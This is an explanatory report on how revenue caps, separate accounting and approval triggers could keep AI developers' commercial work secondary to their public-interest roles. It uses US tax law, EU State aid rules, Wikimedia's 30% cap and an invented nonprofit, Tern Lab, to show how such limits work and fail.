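# Limits on commercial revenue and separate accounting for AI developers with public-interest roles

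## Why commercial income is limited, and the three tools for doing it

Some organisations that develop artificial intelligence (AI) owe a duty to the public as well as to their customers. They include public research bodies, nonprofits (some of which control companies), and public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Training AI models costs more than donors usually give, so many of these organisations sell access to what they make. This revenue pays for research, but it also gives customers and investors influence, and in time they may decide what the organisation builds, publishes and releases.

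Founders, regulators and funders who want to keep an AI developer's commercial work secondary to its public-interest role have three main tools. They can cap commercial income at a fixed share of total income, require separate accounts for commercial work, or require a named body to approve any major shift towards it.

### Four kinds of developer and their money

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a nonprofit that controls a company. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to scale up research and deployment, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In October 2025 the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Foundation owns about 26% of the stock, slightly less than Microsoft, but appoints the company's whole board, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability explained in The Conversation.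 The nonprofit now receives almost no donations. It took in $4,433 in contributions in 2024, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press report based on tax filings. Customers were paying about $50 billion a year as of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the directors. The trust fills four of the seven board seats, but its choice for one of them needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Anthropic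 is funded by sales and investment. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Its stock-market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, and a private share sale alongside it raised another $26 billion. Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 13%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all investors in Anthropic as well as its customers, distributors and competitors, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

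Nonprofit laboratories that don't control a large company depend on grants. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, a Montréal laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the year before (LawZero, 2026). It will spend the money on researchers, a Berlin office and computing capacity in Canada. Bishop (2026) reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* that Google was giving the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, about $5 million plus $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn one of Google's weather models into an open-source tool for projecting climate change.

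Public research bodies also train models. Apertus is a fully open language model built by two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, as part of the Swiss AI Initiative. They trained its 2026 version on Alps, CSCS's supercomputer in Lugano, according to IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*, so public institutions supplied the staff and the machines. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner. The developers give the model away, and other companies do much of the selling. The cloud firm Phoeniqs, for instance, hosts copies of Apertus for business customers.

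### The case for selling and the case for a limit

The first argument for commercial income is that AI development costs more than donors give. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and no donor gives on that scale. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, has also written that the better the company does, the more the OpenAI Foundation's stake is worth and the more the Foundation can spend on philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* presents his argument alongside critics' doubts.

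The Foundation's wealth has so far grown much faster than its spending. Its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 0.025% of that value, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair to the Foundation, because the restructuring that settled its stake closed only in October. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, which would still be 0.6% of the year-end figure.

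Wide use may also be a public benefit. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who specialises in nonprofits, told the Associated Press that people focus on where OpenAI's money goes, but that it matters just as much whether the product serves humanity. A chatbot that millions of people use every day could do more good than an open model that few of them can run. Apertus has passed four million downloads, but Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, concedes that it remains unclear how far the model's potential is turning into actual use, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Anthropic treats public benefit and commercial purposes as largely inseparable. It keeps safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits in-house because they have both public benefit and for-profit value, according to its *Investing in the public benefit*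 (2026).

That reasoning leaves out work that has public value but no commercial value. A company might study a danger that no customer worries about, publish a method that rivals could copy, or hold back a profitable product because it is unsafe. Nobody pays for these things, and they compete with paid work for staff and machines. To address this, Anthropic is committing 5% of its shares to a wholly owned fund. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund can pay for work outside the company, but it does not limit what the company does internally.

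Evidence that commercial pressure has already changed developers' conduct is suggestive at best. Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 clearly had leverage, because their money would become debt unless the organisation became a more conventional for-profit business. In its tax filing for 2024, OpenAI also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and the word "safely" from its mission statement. The scholar who noticed this took it as a sign that profit now comes before safety, but a change of wording is weak evidence of a change in behaviour. The fall in the nonprofit's spending, from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, is even weaker evidence, because the work moved into the new subsidiary.

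Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that it would be unwise to list the company on the stock market while there were such questions about safety, and that nobody should let profit incentives get in the way, according to Сега's *Ръководителят на OpenAI не отрече, че ИИ може да унищожи човечеството*, a Bulgarian report on a Fortune interview. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite line when Anthropic listed two months later, saying that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", as Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, for example when competitors with looser safeguards start to win customers.

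Long-term spending commitments would make that test harder to pass. Anthropic must pay for much of its contracted computing even if it doesn't use it, according to the Wall Street Journal's reading of the prospectus, cited in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could forgo some sales for a while, but not for the whole life of the contracts.

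Limiting commercial income also has drawbacks. An organisation that sells less must raise more from other funders, who have their own interests. Google is paying Ai2 to develop a Google model. LawZero chose the nonprofit form to insulate itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Yet two governments now back it, and Canada's AI minister described the money as a way to strengthen the country's sovereign AI capacity. Limits may also deter investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that PBC status alone could lead some investors to mark the shares down. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, so any such discount did not spoil the sale. A hard cap on sales would burden investors much more than a PBC's duty to balance interests.

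The duty to balance sets no numerical standard. A PBC's board decides how to weigh the interests and what to report about them. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter from critics of OpenAI's restructuring to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, pointed out that under Delaware law only significant shareholders can enforce a PBC's public benefit. Its signatories knew of no reported case in which any had done so. An outsider who suspects that sales are crowding out the mission therefore has nothing to measure and nobody to complain to. The three tools are meant to fill these two gaps.

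### Caps, accounts and approvals

A cap on the commercial share limits commercial activity as a proportion of all activity. A revenue cap limits the share of income that can come from sales; the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, has set its cap at 30%. A capacity cap limits the share of machines, staff time or computing time that can be used for commercial work.

Separate accounting means recording the income, costs and funding of commercial and public-interest work in distinct accounts under fixed rules. Public-interest work is what the organisation does for the public under a charter, law or grant condition, such as open research, free access or safety work. Joint costs, which serve both kinds of work, are the main difficulty. If a laboratory trains one model that customers rent and researchers download for free, it needs an allocation key, a rule that divides the cost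 by computing hours, usage or income. Without a sound key, outsiders cannot detect a cross-subsidy, in which money meant for one activity pays for the other.

An approval trigger is a defined event that cannot go ahead until a named body has received notice or given consent. The event might be the sale of a subsidiary, an exclusive licence to a customer, or a change to the cap. The body might be a regulator, a trust or a major funder.

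Tern Lab, an invented nonprofit, shows why one tool is rarely enough. Tern receives $7.5 million a year in grants and earns $2.5 million by selling access to its model. Its charter caps commercial revenue at 30% of total income, and it stands at 25%. A new customer offers $2 million a year, which would raise sales to $4.5 million out of $12 million, or 37.5%, and breach the cap. The director avoids this by describing $1.5 million of the contract as a research grant. Reported sales are then $3 million, or 25% of income, although the customer pays the same amount for the same service. The cap is useless unless Tern has accounts with a fixed definition of commercial revenue.

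Accounts can also mislead. Suppose that Tern spends $4 million on training its model and $2.5 million on serving customers, who use three-quarters of the computing time when the model runs. If Tern books all the training as research, its commercial side shows a surplus of $2 million ($4.5 million in income less $2.5 million in serving costs). If it divides the training bill by computing time, customers must bear $3 million of it, and the commercial side runs a deficit of $1 million, which the grants cover. Because both sets of books add up, the accounts need an audit, and only someone independent with access to the usage logs can establish that the second is fairer. The auditor could also see from the logs that customers use 75% of the computing time but supply 37.5% of the income, which nobody would find by applying a revenue cap alone.

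Tern's board could get around its 30% cap more simply by voting to raise it to 40%. Accountants would have no grounds to object, and donors who gave because of the 30% cap might not hear about the change until a year later. An approval trigger stops the board from doing this on its own, provided the trigger covers the cap, the definition of commercial revenue and the allocation key, since changing any of them can have the same effect. The approving body also needs audited accounts, because otherwise it must rely on the managers to report how close Tern is to its limit.

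### Revenue caps and profit caps

A revenue cap is easy to confuse with a profit cap, which limits what investors may earn but not how much the developer sells. OpenAI used to have a profit cap, set for Microsoft at 100 times its initial investment. If an investor put $1 million into Tern on the same terms, it could receive up to $100 million, and Tern could get 99% of its income from customers without breaching the cap. Under a revenue cap alone, Tern's sales could not exceed 30% of its income, but an investor with a claim on the profits from those sales could collect them indefinitely.

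A profit cap therefore affects who ends up with the money, and matters most if AI becomes enormously profitable, while a revenue cap affects which income the organisation depends on from year to year. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier, and reported an operating loss of $567 million. A cap on the profits it could distribute would not have slowed that growth in sales.

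Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to operate under a revenue cap in late 2026. McKay's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* reports that the restructuring removed even the limit on investors' returns. The safeguards that came with it concern who appoints the board and when a safety committee may halt a release. The front of Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's duty to balance interests, its trust, and a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. These arrangements determine who governs the company and do not limit its sales. Even a cap that held commercial revenue to 50% of total income would be hard to imagine at Anthropic, which would have needed $33 billion in gifts and public funding over nine months to match its sales. That is more than a hundred times what Canada and Germany have offered LawZero.

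## Deciding which activities count as commercial

A cap on commercial revenue or a requirement for separate accounts needs a rule for sorting activities into commercial and public-interest work. Without one, managers can relabel sales as grants, as Tern Lab's director did. US tax law already separates a nonprofit's related business from its unrelated business, and European Union (EU) subsidy law separates economic from non-economic activity. Lawmakers did not design these tests for AI developers or revenue caps, but a charter or funding agreement could use either one. A simpler alternative is to count every sale to a customer as commercial.

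### The US test: does the trade serve the purpose?

A tax-exempt nonprofit in the United States still pays tax on income from an "unrelated trade or business". Under section 513 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Unrelated trade or business* (2010), a trade is unrelated if running it is not substantially related to the organisation's exempt purpose. The organisation's need for the money and the good it does with the profits don't make a trade related.

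*Definition of unrelated trade or business*, a US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) regulation that applies this section of the tax code, makes income taxable only if it meets three conditions. First, the income must come from a trade or business, which covers almost any sale of goods or services. Second, the organisation must carry on the trade regularly, much as a commercial firm would. A hospital charity that runs a sandwich stand for two weeks at a state fair does not meet this condition, but one that runs a commercial car park every Saturday does. Third, the trade must not be substantially related to the organisation's tax-exempt purpose.

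The last condition causes most of the difficulty. To be related, a sale must "contribute importantly" to the purpose in some way other than raising money. A performing arts school can charge admission to its pupils' shows tax-free, because performing for an audience is part of their training. A research organisation with an experimental dairy herd can sell the milk tax-free, because the research produces it. If it turns the milk into ice cream, the income from the ice cream is taxable unless the manufacturing also serves the purpose. If a trade is partly related but larger than the purpose reasonably requires, the income from the excess is unrelated.

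The regulation also counts a trade separately when an organisation runs it as part of another activity. For example, a hospital pharmacy's regular sales of medicines to the general public are a trade of their own, even though the pharmacy also supplies the hospital's patients.

Section 512 of the Internal Revenue Code excludes some research income from the tax even when the work is unrelated. It excludes income from research for US federal, state or local government. It also excludes all research income of colleges, universities and hospitals, and of organisations that exist mainly to do fundamental research and make the results freely available. An early IRS ruling held that ordinary product testing is not research, and that research done mainly for commercial use is not fundamental.

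A nonprofit's taxable unrelated income is a poor measure of how much of its revenue is commercial, because the exclusions are generous. An American university that does paid research for a chip maker owes no tax on the fee, whether or not the work serves the university's purpose. Section 512 also excludes royalties, so a nonprofit that licensed its model to an outside cloud company for royalties might report no unrelated income.

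A separate regulation determines whether a laboratory's research earns it tax exemption in the first place. Under the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2012), research may be basic or applied, but the organisation must do it in the public interest. It can meet this requirement in any of three ways:

- It makes the results, including patents and formulas, available to everyone on equal terms.
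- It does the research for US federal, state or local government.
- It directs the research towards benefiting the public, for example by seeking a cure for a disease or publishing what it finds.

Any one of these is enough, so secret research for a US defence agency qualifies, as does published research whose corporate sponsor owns the patents. A laboratory loses its claim if it works only for its founders and they are not charities, or if it keeps control of a significant share of its patents, processes or formulas without making them available to the public. The regulation long predates modern AI, and it is unclear whether a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would count as a process or formula. The answer would matter to any nonprofit laboratory that keeps its best model private.

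### The EU test: is there a market?

EU law restricts the aid that governments may give to businesses, known as State aid, so officials have to decide which organisations are businesses. Under the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the notion of State aid* (2016), offering goods or services on a market is an economic activity, whatever the organisation's legal form and whether or not it intends to make a profit. Officials classify each activity separately, so a laboratory can be a business when it sells a chatbot but not when it does research. The Commission declined to list all non-economic activities because political choices and economic developments can change an activity's classification.

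For research organisations the Commission was more specific. Its 2022 framework on research aid, which the EFTA Surveillance Authority (2022) adopted for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, generally treats these activities as non-economic:

- public education that the state mainly funds and supervises;
- independent research, including joint projects in which the partners share the risks and results;
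- wide distribution of results on equal terms, for example as open software;
- knowledge transfer, such as licensing or creating spin-off companies, if all the profits go back into the organisation's primary activities.

Renting laboratories to companies, supplying services to them and doing contract research are economic activities. In contract research, the customer typically sets the terms, owns the results and bears the risk of failure, so the work is not independent even if the science is excellent. The framework allows economic activity as a sideline, using up to 20% of annual capacity, under certain conditions.

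Whether an activity counts as commercial can also depend on who pays for it. Public hospitals that treat everyone free of charge as part of a national health service are not businesses, but hospitals that charge patients or their insurers usually are. A public university's teaching stays non-economic if student fees cover only a fraction of the cost, but a course that students finance entirely is economic. The Commission applies similar reasoning to museums. Much of the uncertainty concerns activities whose users pay more than a fraction of the cost but not all of it.

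The biggest difference from US law is the role of purpose. *The Flexible Boundary between Economic and Non-economic Activities*, a Lexxion legal commentary on a court case about public data, describes the EU definition as functional and independent of an institution's objectives. A European nonprofit cannot defend a sale by showing that it serves the mission, as an American one can, but it can point to how the activity is funded and what happens to the profits.

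### The contract test: is there a sale?

Under the contract test, which has no statutory basis, a payment is commercial revenue if the payer receives goods, a service, access or a licence in return and would be entitled to stop paying if the developer stopped supplying it. The developer's mission, the price and the customer's good character do not affect the result.

This makes the test stricter than EU law. If a laboratory spends $500 per student on a course and charges each student $50, the EU approach to public education would probably ignore the fee, while the contract test counts the $50 as commercial revenue. The test depends on what the parties agreed to exchange, regardless of the document's title. Tern's new customer was paying for access to a model, so the whole contract is a sale, including the part the director called a grant. A real grant can have conditions, such as a report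 on how Tern spent the money, without becoming a sale.

### Six cases

The table applies the three tests to Tern, treating it as a tax-exempt research nonprofit that is not a university. Its charter commits it to AI research for the public benefit. "Commercial" means unrelated in the US column and economic in the EU column. Neither set of rules deals specifically with these products, so the entries apply the general rules to them.

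| Activity | US relatedness test | EU economic-activity test | Contract test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid chatbot subscription | Uncertain, probably commercial | Commercial | Commercial |
| Free chatbot tier with advertising | Advertising almost certainly commercial | Advertising commercial; free service uncertain, probably commercial | Advertising commercial; free use is not a sale |
| Model sold to a hospital at cost | Uncertain | Uncertain: a hosted service is commercial, a licence may not be | Commercial |
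| Government contract | Not commercial if it is research for a US public body; otherwise uncertain | Uncertain: services probably commercial, funding for independent research not | Commercial |
| Paid safety testing of another firm's model | Uncertain: depends on the type of testing and on publication | Commercial | Commercial |
| Open weights with paid support | Weights not commercial; support uncertain | Weights not commercial; support commercial | Weights not commercial; support commercial |

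The subscription can be compared to the dairy herd. If Tern sells plain access to the model as its researchers left it, that is like selling the herd's milk. Selling a consumer chatbot with phone apps, a marketing campaign and features designed to keep subscribers is closer to selling ice cream. No authority has fixed the line between the two, and most products would fall somewhere between them.

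Advertising is easier to classify because the IRS regulation includes a close parallel. In its example, a nonprofit that promotes classical music runs a radio station whose broadcasts serve its purpose. Its income from selling airtime to advertisers counts as unrelated, even though the broadcasts attract the audience. In *U. S. v. American College of Physicians* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar result for advertisements in a medical journal, but it declined to adopt a blanket rule and looked at how the college ran its advertising. Advertising that taught readers something important might count as related. In the EU, the Commission treats cultural activities that depend mainly on user fees or other commercial income as economic. By the same reasoning, a free chatbot that depends mainly on advertising is probably economic.

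Selling to the hospital at cost doesn't settle whether Tern's activity is commercial in either the US or the EU. Under the US regulation, an unrelated trade remains unrelated even if it makes no profit, so Tern would have to show that supplying the model advances its research purpose, or that it is selling the model as the research left it. In the EU, if Tern runs the model for the hospital, it is offering a service on a market. If it licenses the model for the hospital to run, it could argue that this is knowledge transfer, and at cost there are no profits to reinvest.

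US and EU law treat government contracts differently. US law treats research for American public bodies as serving the public interest and excludes the income from tax, but this exclusion doesn't cover research for a foreign ministry or a contract to supply chatbots to civil servants. The EU has no equivalent rule for research that a government buys. Money for independent research is public funding there, while a specified service provided for a fee looks like an ordinary sale.

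The US rules differ most on safety testing. Testing products for public safety is itself an exempt purpose, and the regulation gives consumer goods such as electrical products as examples. Ordinary product testing is not scientific research, but original research into another company's model would be. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) accepts company-sponsored research as in the public interest if the results are published promptly. If the parties withhold the results, or delay publication well beyond the time needed to secure ownership rights, the work becomes an unrelated trade. Tern's classification of a safety test could therefore depend on a confidentiality clause. Under EU rules, the test would be a service to a company whether or not Tern published the results.

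All three tests treat the free release of open weights and the paid support as separate activities. The US treatment of the support is uncertain. Teaching users to run a research model might contribute importantly to Tern's purpose, but round-the-clock technical service for a bank probably would not.

### When deployment is the mission

Suppose Tern rewrites its charter to change its purpose from research to giving as many people as possible access to useful AI. Each subscription now advances that purpose directly by giving one more person access, however Tern spends the money, and it is hard to call that link insubstantial. The subscription, the hospital sale and the paid support all become related to Tern's purpose, and its commercial share falls to almost nothing without any change in its behaviour.

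Tern's original income is 25% commercial under the contract test and 0% under the relatedness test. If sales grow to $92.5 million while grants stay at $7.5 million, the commercial share rises to 92.5% under the contract test but stays at 0% under the relatedness test, so a 30% cap based on relatedness would never limit Tern's sales.

The argument has a legitimate basis. Charities often charge for what they exist to provide, as the performing arts school does, and the IRS regulation expressly allows a nonprofit to run a business as a substantial part of its activities if the business furthers its purpose. Anthropic's view that its two purposes are largely inseparable would likewise make most of the company's revenue count as public-interest income.

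US law has some safeguards against this. The rule on excessive scale fails when the purpose has no natural limit, since a developer that wants to serve all of humanity can hardly sell more than its purpose requires. Judging each activity separately works better, because advertising stays commercial whatever the chatbot's purpose. The ban on private benefit is stronger still. In one of the regulation's examples, a museum promotes the arts by exhibiting and selling the work of unknown artists, but it does not qualify for exemption because it passes 90% of the proceeds to the artists, so its main activity serves private interests. The same objection would apply to an AI company with investors. But that rule decides whether an organisation as a whole deserves its exemption, so it would not help a board, funder or attorney general who had borrowed the relatedness test to cap the sales of a PBC,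 which has no exemption to lose.

### Classifying by who pays, and on what terms

The best reply is that although deployment can be a public benefit, a cap is meant to stop a developer from depending on customers. A customer who can cancel a $10 million contract has the same leverage whether the product cures diseases or writes advertising slogans. Congress meant the US relatedness test to protect taxpaying firms from untaxed competitors, not to measure that leverage. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri recounted this purpose from the 1950 debates in its *Midwest Research Institute v. United States* (1983) decision.

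Whoever applies a cap should therefore start with the contract test and, where the payment is ambiguous, examine its terms. Signs that the work is commercial include the payer choosing the work, owning the results, being able to delay publication or receiving something that the public does not. The EU's description of contract research already uses several of these. An outsider can check them against the contract, and a developer cannot change them by rewriting its mission statement.

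The drawback of this approach is that it counts good sales as well as bad ones. If Tern, with its 30% cap, sells its model to the hospital at cost for $1 million, its sales rise to $3.5 million out of $11 million, or 31.8%. To stay under the cap, it must turn the hospital away, drop another customer, or give the hospital the model for free and find $1 million elsewhere. A nonprofit that charges thousands of poor users a small fee also looks more commercial than one funded entirely by a single billionaire, although the billionaire may have far more influence than those users do.

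Exempting sales at cost would help the hospital, but people could disagree about what counts as cost. Tern could charge only for running the model or add a share of the training bill, and either price could be called "at cost." Exempting sales that serve the mission would bring back the relatedness test.

Reading the terms also takes legal skill. Google's gift to Ai2 looks like a grant because anyone can use the resulting tool, but also like a purchase because the tool builds on Google's own model. European research organisations have struggled with such distinctions under State aid law. EARTO, which represents research and technology organisations, found knowledge gaps at both universities and companies, and some read the limits as stricter than they are. In October 2026, The Guild was still asking for practical guidance and more flexible ways to value intellectual property in *Universities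 call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026), a response to the Commission's draft of a new State aid regulation.

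## Calculating a cap on the commercial share

Whoever writes a cap on the commercial share must choose a percentage, what to measure (income, costs or capacity), what total to measure it against, and over what period. The Wikimedia Foundation caps its sales as a share of income, while EU rules on research aid use a share of yearly capacity. The two methods can produce very different results for the same organisation.

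### From a percentage to a ceiling

Suppose that commercial income, C, may be at most a share k of total income, and that all other income is P. Total income is C + P, so the rule is:

C ≤ k × (C + P)

Subtracting k × C from both sides gives C × (1 − k) ≤ k × P. Dividing by (1 − k) gives the ceiling:

C ≤ P × k / (1 − k)

At a cap of 30%, k / (1 − k) is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A developer can therefore earn up to about 43 cents from sales for each dollar of grants, donations or other non-commercial income.

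| Cap (k) | Sales allowed per $1 of other income | Other income needed per $1 of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.11 | $9.00 |
| 20% | $0.25 | $4.00 |
| 30% | $0.43 | $2.33 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 75% | $3.00 | $0.33 |

Tern Lab, with $7.5 million in grants and a 30% cap, can sell up to $3.21 million a year. It sells $2.5 million now, so it could sell about $710,000 more. To take on the $2 million customer without relabelling anything, it would need $10.5 million of other income, or another $3 million in grants every year.

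The dollar limit on commercial sales rises faster than the percentage cap. If Tern's board raised the cap by a third, from 30% to 40%, permitted sales would rise by 56%, from $3.21 million to $5 million.

Once an organisation reaches its cap, its sales can grow no faster than its other income. If Tern is at the cap and its grants rise by 4%, its sales may also rise by only 4%, even if demand for its model doubles. If a funder withdraws $1 million, Tern must also give up about $430,000 of sales, so it loses about $1.43 million in all. The cap therefore makes a funding crisis worse, because the organisation can't sell more to replace the lost income.

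The formula also assumes that sales don't affect donations. If each dollar of sales reduces donations by d dollars, the ceiling falls to P × k / (1 − k + k × d), where P is what the organisation would raise if it sold nothing. If each dollar of sales reduced Tern's grants by 20 cents, its ceiling would be $2.96 million instead of $3.21 million.

### Wikimedia's 30% cap

The Wikimedia Foundation sells data access to companies that develop frontier AI models, though it doesn't develop them itself. Its commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, offers high-volume feeds of Wikipedia and related projects, with guaranteed levels of service. The content stays free for anyone to use, so customers pay for speed, capacity and reliability. Enterprise is a limited liability company with the Foundation as its only member, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Are you the Wikimedia Foundation or an independent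 company*, and all its revenue goes towards the Foundation's charitable mission.

The Foundation's board set out principles for this revenue in October 2021, when the service launched. *Wikimedia Enterprise* (2021), by the open-knowledge think tank Open Future, explained that one concern was that high sales might deter donors. Open Future put 30% of the Foundation's revenue at the time at about $50 million. That understates the cap, because new sales also increase total revenue. With about $167 million in other income, the cap would have permitted roughly $71 million in Enterprise sales.

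In May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation replaced the 2021 principles with a formal Commercial Sales and Contracts Policy. The policy limits revenue from commercial sales and contracts to 30% of the Foundation's total revenue in a fiscal year. The limit covers Enterprise's sales and royalties, the merchandise shop, and any other company the Foundation owns or controls. The policy is close to the contract test because it counts sales whether or not they serve the mission.

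Management must give the board advance notice of exceptional contracts, such as those with a large value, unusual terms or a risk to the Foundation's reputation. The board usually has seven business days to review them, but its consent is not required. The policy sets no dollar threshold, so managers judge which contracts are exceptional. Customers may also stay anonymous, which makes it harder for outsiders to see how much the Foundation depends on any one of them.

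The policy requires the Foundation to publish Enterprise's revenue and expenses at least once a year and to review the policy every three years. Managers also present projected sales to the board's audit committee when it reviews the next year's budget. A yearly cap needs such forecasts because the final share isn't known until the year ends. The policy sets no penalty for exceeding 30% and gives no outside body a say in changing the figure.

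In the year to June 2025, Enterprise earned $8.3 million in revenue, up 148% from the year before, and made its first full-year profit, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise Financial Report* for that year. In the year to June 2026, revenue rose another 58% to $13.1 million and net profit nearly doubled to $7.4 million, according to the next edition of the report (2026). Enterprise had 16 paying customers at the end of that year. Those it had announced since the previous report included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity.

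The Wikimedia Foundation's total revenue was $245.5 million in 2025–26 (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). Its total for 2024–25 was $215.9 million, according to its audited accounts and its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the annual form that US nonprofits file with the IRS. The table applies the formula to both years.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise revenue | $8.3 million | $13.1 million |
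| Total revenue | $215.9 million | $245.5 million |
| Enterprise's share | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Ceiling at 30% | $89.0 million | $99.6 million |
| Share of the ceiling used | 9% | 13% |

Enterprise could have sold more than seven times as much in 2025–26 without breaching the cap, so the Foundation has not yet had to turn down a contract to comply with it. Other organisations can learn from Wikimedia how to write and report a cap, but not whether a board will keep to one when doing so means giving up revenue.

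If Enterprise's revenue kept growing by 58% a year and other income stayed flat, sales would pass the ceiling in the fifth year, 2030–31. If other income grew by 10% a year, they would pass it a year later. The Foundation has not forecast such growth. It aimed for only 10% in 2025–26, and its target for 2026–27 is $18.5 million in annual contracts. If Enterprise earned that much and other income stayed the same, its share would be 7.4%.

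A single contract could bring Enterprise to the cap sooner. The Wikimedia Foundation says that a few large contracts can change Enterprise's revenue dramatically, and did so in 2025–26. Enterprise had about $86 million of room left under the cap. Anthropic takes in that much in roughly half a day at its third-quarter rate of sales.

The Foundation says the cap is meant to keep most of its funding coming from small donations by millions of readers. The cap serves that purpose only indirectly. Donations and grants made up about 87% of audited revenue in 2024–25, but the policy would allow the 70% of income outside the cap to come from a handful of wealthy donors or from investments.

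### Which income goes into the total

The policy's phrase "total revenue via all sources" is still open to interpretation. For 2024–25, the Wikimedia Foundation reported total revenue of $215.9 million in its audited accounts and $205.4 million on its tax return. According to the reconciliation in the return, the audited figure includes $9.1 million of unrealised gains (increases in the value of investments it had not sold) and $1.8 million of donated services. The tax return leaves out both and adds back $0.3 million of investment expenses.

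The Foundation's other published figures suggest a third total of about $208 million. It reported Enterprise's share for the year as 4.0%, not 3.8%, and said total revenue grew by 18% in 2025–26. Both figures fit $208 million much better than $215.9 million.

| Total revenue used for 2024–25 | Ceiling at 30% |
|---|---|
| Tax return, $205.4 million | $84.5 million |
| Implied by the reported share and growth, about $208 million | About $85.6 million |
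| Audited accounts, $215.9 million | $89.0 million |

The difference doesn't matter while Enterprise sells $8 million or $13 million a year. But a gap of $4.5 million could determine whether an organisation close to its limit must turn away a customer. A cap should therefore specify which line of the accounts supplies the total.

Unrealised gains are the worst candidate for inclusion. They provide no cash to spend, but under a 30% cap each dollar of them permits another 43 cents of sales. Wikimedia's unrealised gains of $9.1 million in 2024–25 added about $3.9 million to its ceiling. If the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion interest in OpenAI rose in value by 10% and the gain counted as other income, a 30% cap would permit an extra $7.2 billion of sales. A fall in the market could push an organisation over its limit even if its sales had not changed.

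Realised investment income is harder to classify. It pays for real work and no customer controls it, but including it in the total can hide a change in commercial revenue. Enterprise's revenue rose by 58% in 2025–26, yet its share of the total rose by only 1.3 percentage points, mainly because investment income and donations also grew.

Gifts in kind raise a similar problem. Google's $1.8 million in cloud credits for Ai2 would permit about $770,000 of sales if they counted as other income under a 30% cap. Counting them is reasonable if they replace computing time that Ai2 would have bought, but less so if the donor sets an inflated price for time that would otherwise stand idle. Sales can also be made in kind. Some of Enterprise's 2024–25 contracts were for support in kind instead of money, so a cap that counted only cash would miss them.

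The cap also depends on which organisations' revenue is counted. The Wikimedia Foundation's policy counts only the Foundation's own revenue. The Wikimedia Endowment, a separate charity that raises money for the same projects, had $17.4 million in fundraising income in 2025–26. Including this income in the total would raise the ceiling by about $7.5 million, even though the Foundation itself would have received no more money.

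Using tax categories would make the commercial share much lower. The Foundation's 2024–25 return lists $8,267,917 of royalties and $30,000 of service revenue, which add up to the $8.298 million that Enterprise reported, so nearly all of Enterprise's income appears to have counted as royalties. Royalties fall outside the tax on unrelated business, so the Foundation's unrelated business revenue for the year, including merchandise, was $222,965, or 0.1% of the total on its return. A cap based on this figure would have left out almost everything Enterprise sells.

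The same return contains a useful model for deciding what to count in the total. US charities like the Foundation must show that they receive enough support from the public, usually at least a third of their total support. The calculation leaves out unusual grants and gains from selling capital assets, and it counts a private donor's gifts as public support only up to 2% of the total. Public support made up 94.6% of the Foundation's total. The test is not a commercial cap, because its total excludes income from activities related to the charity's purpose, but a cap could treat large gifts the same way.

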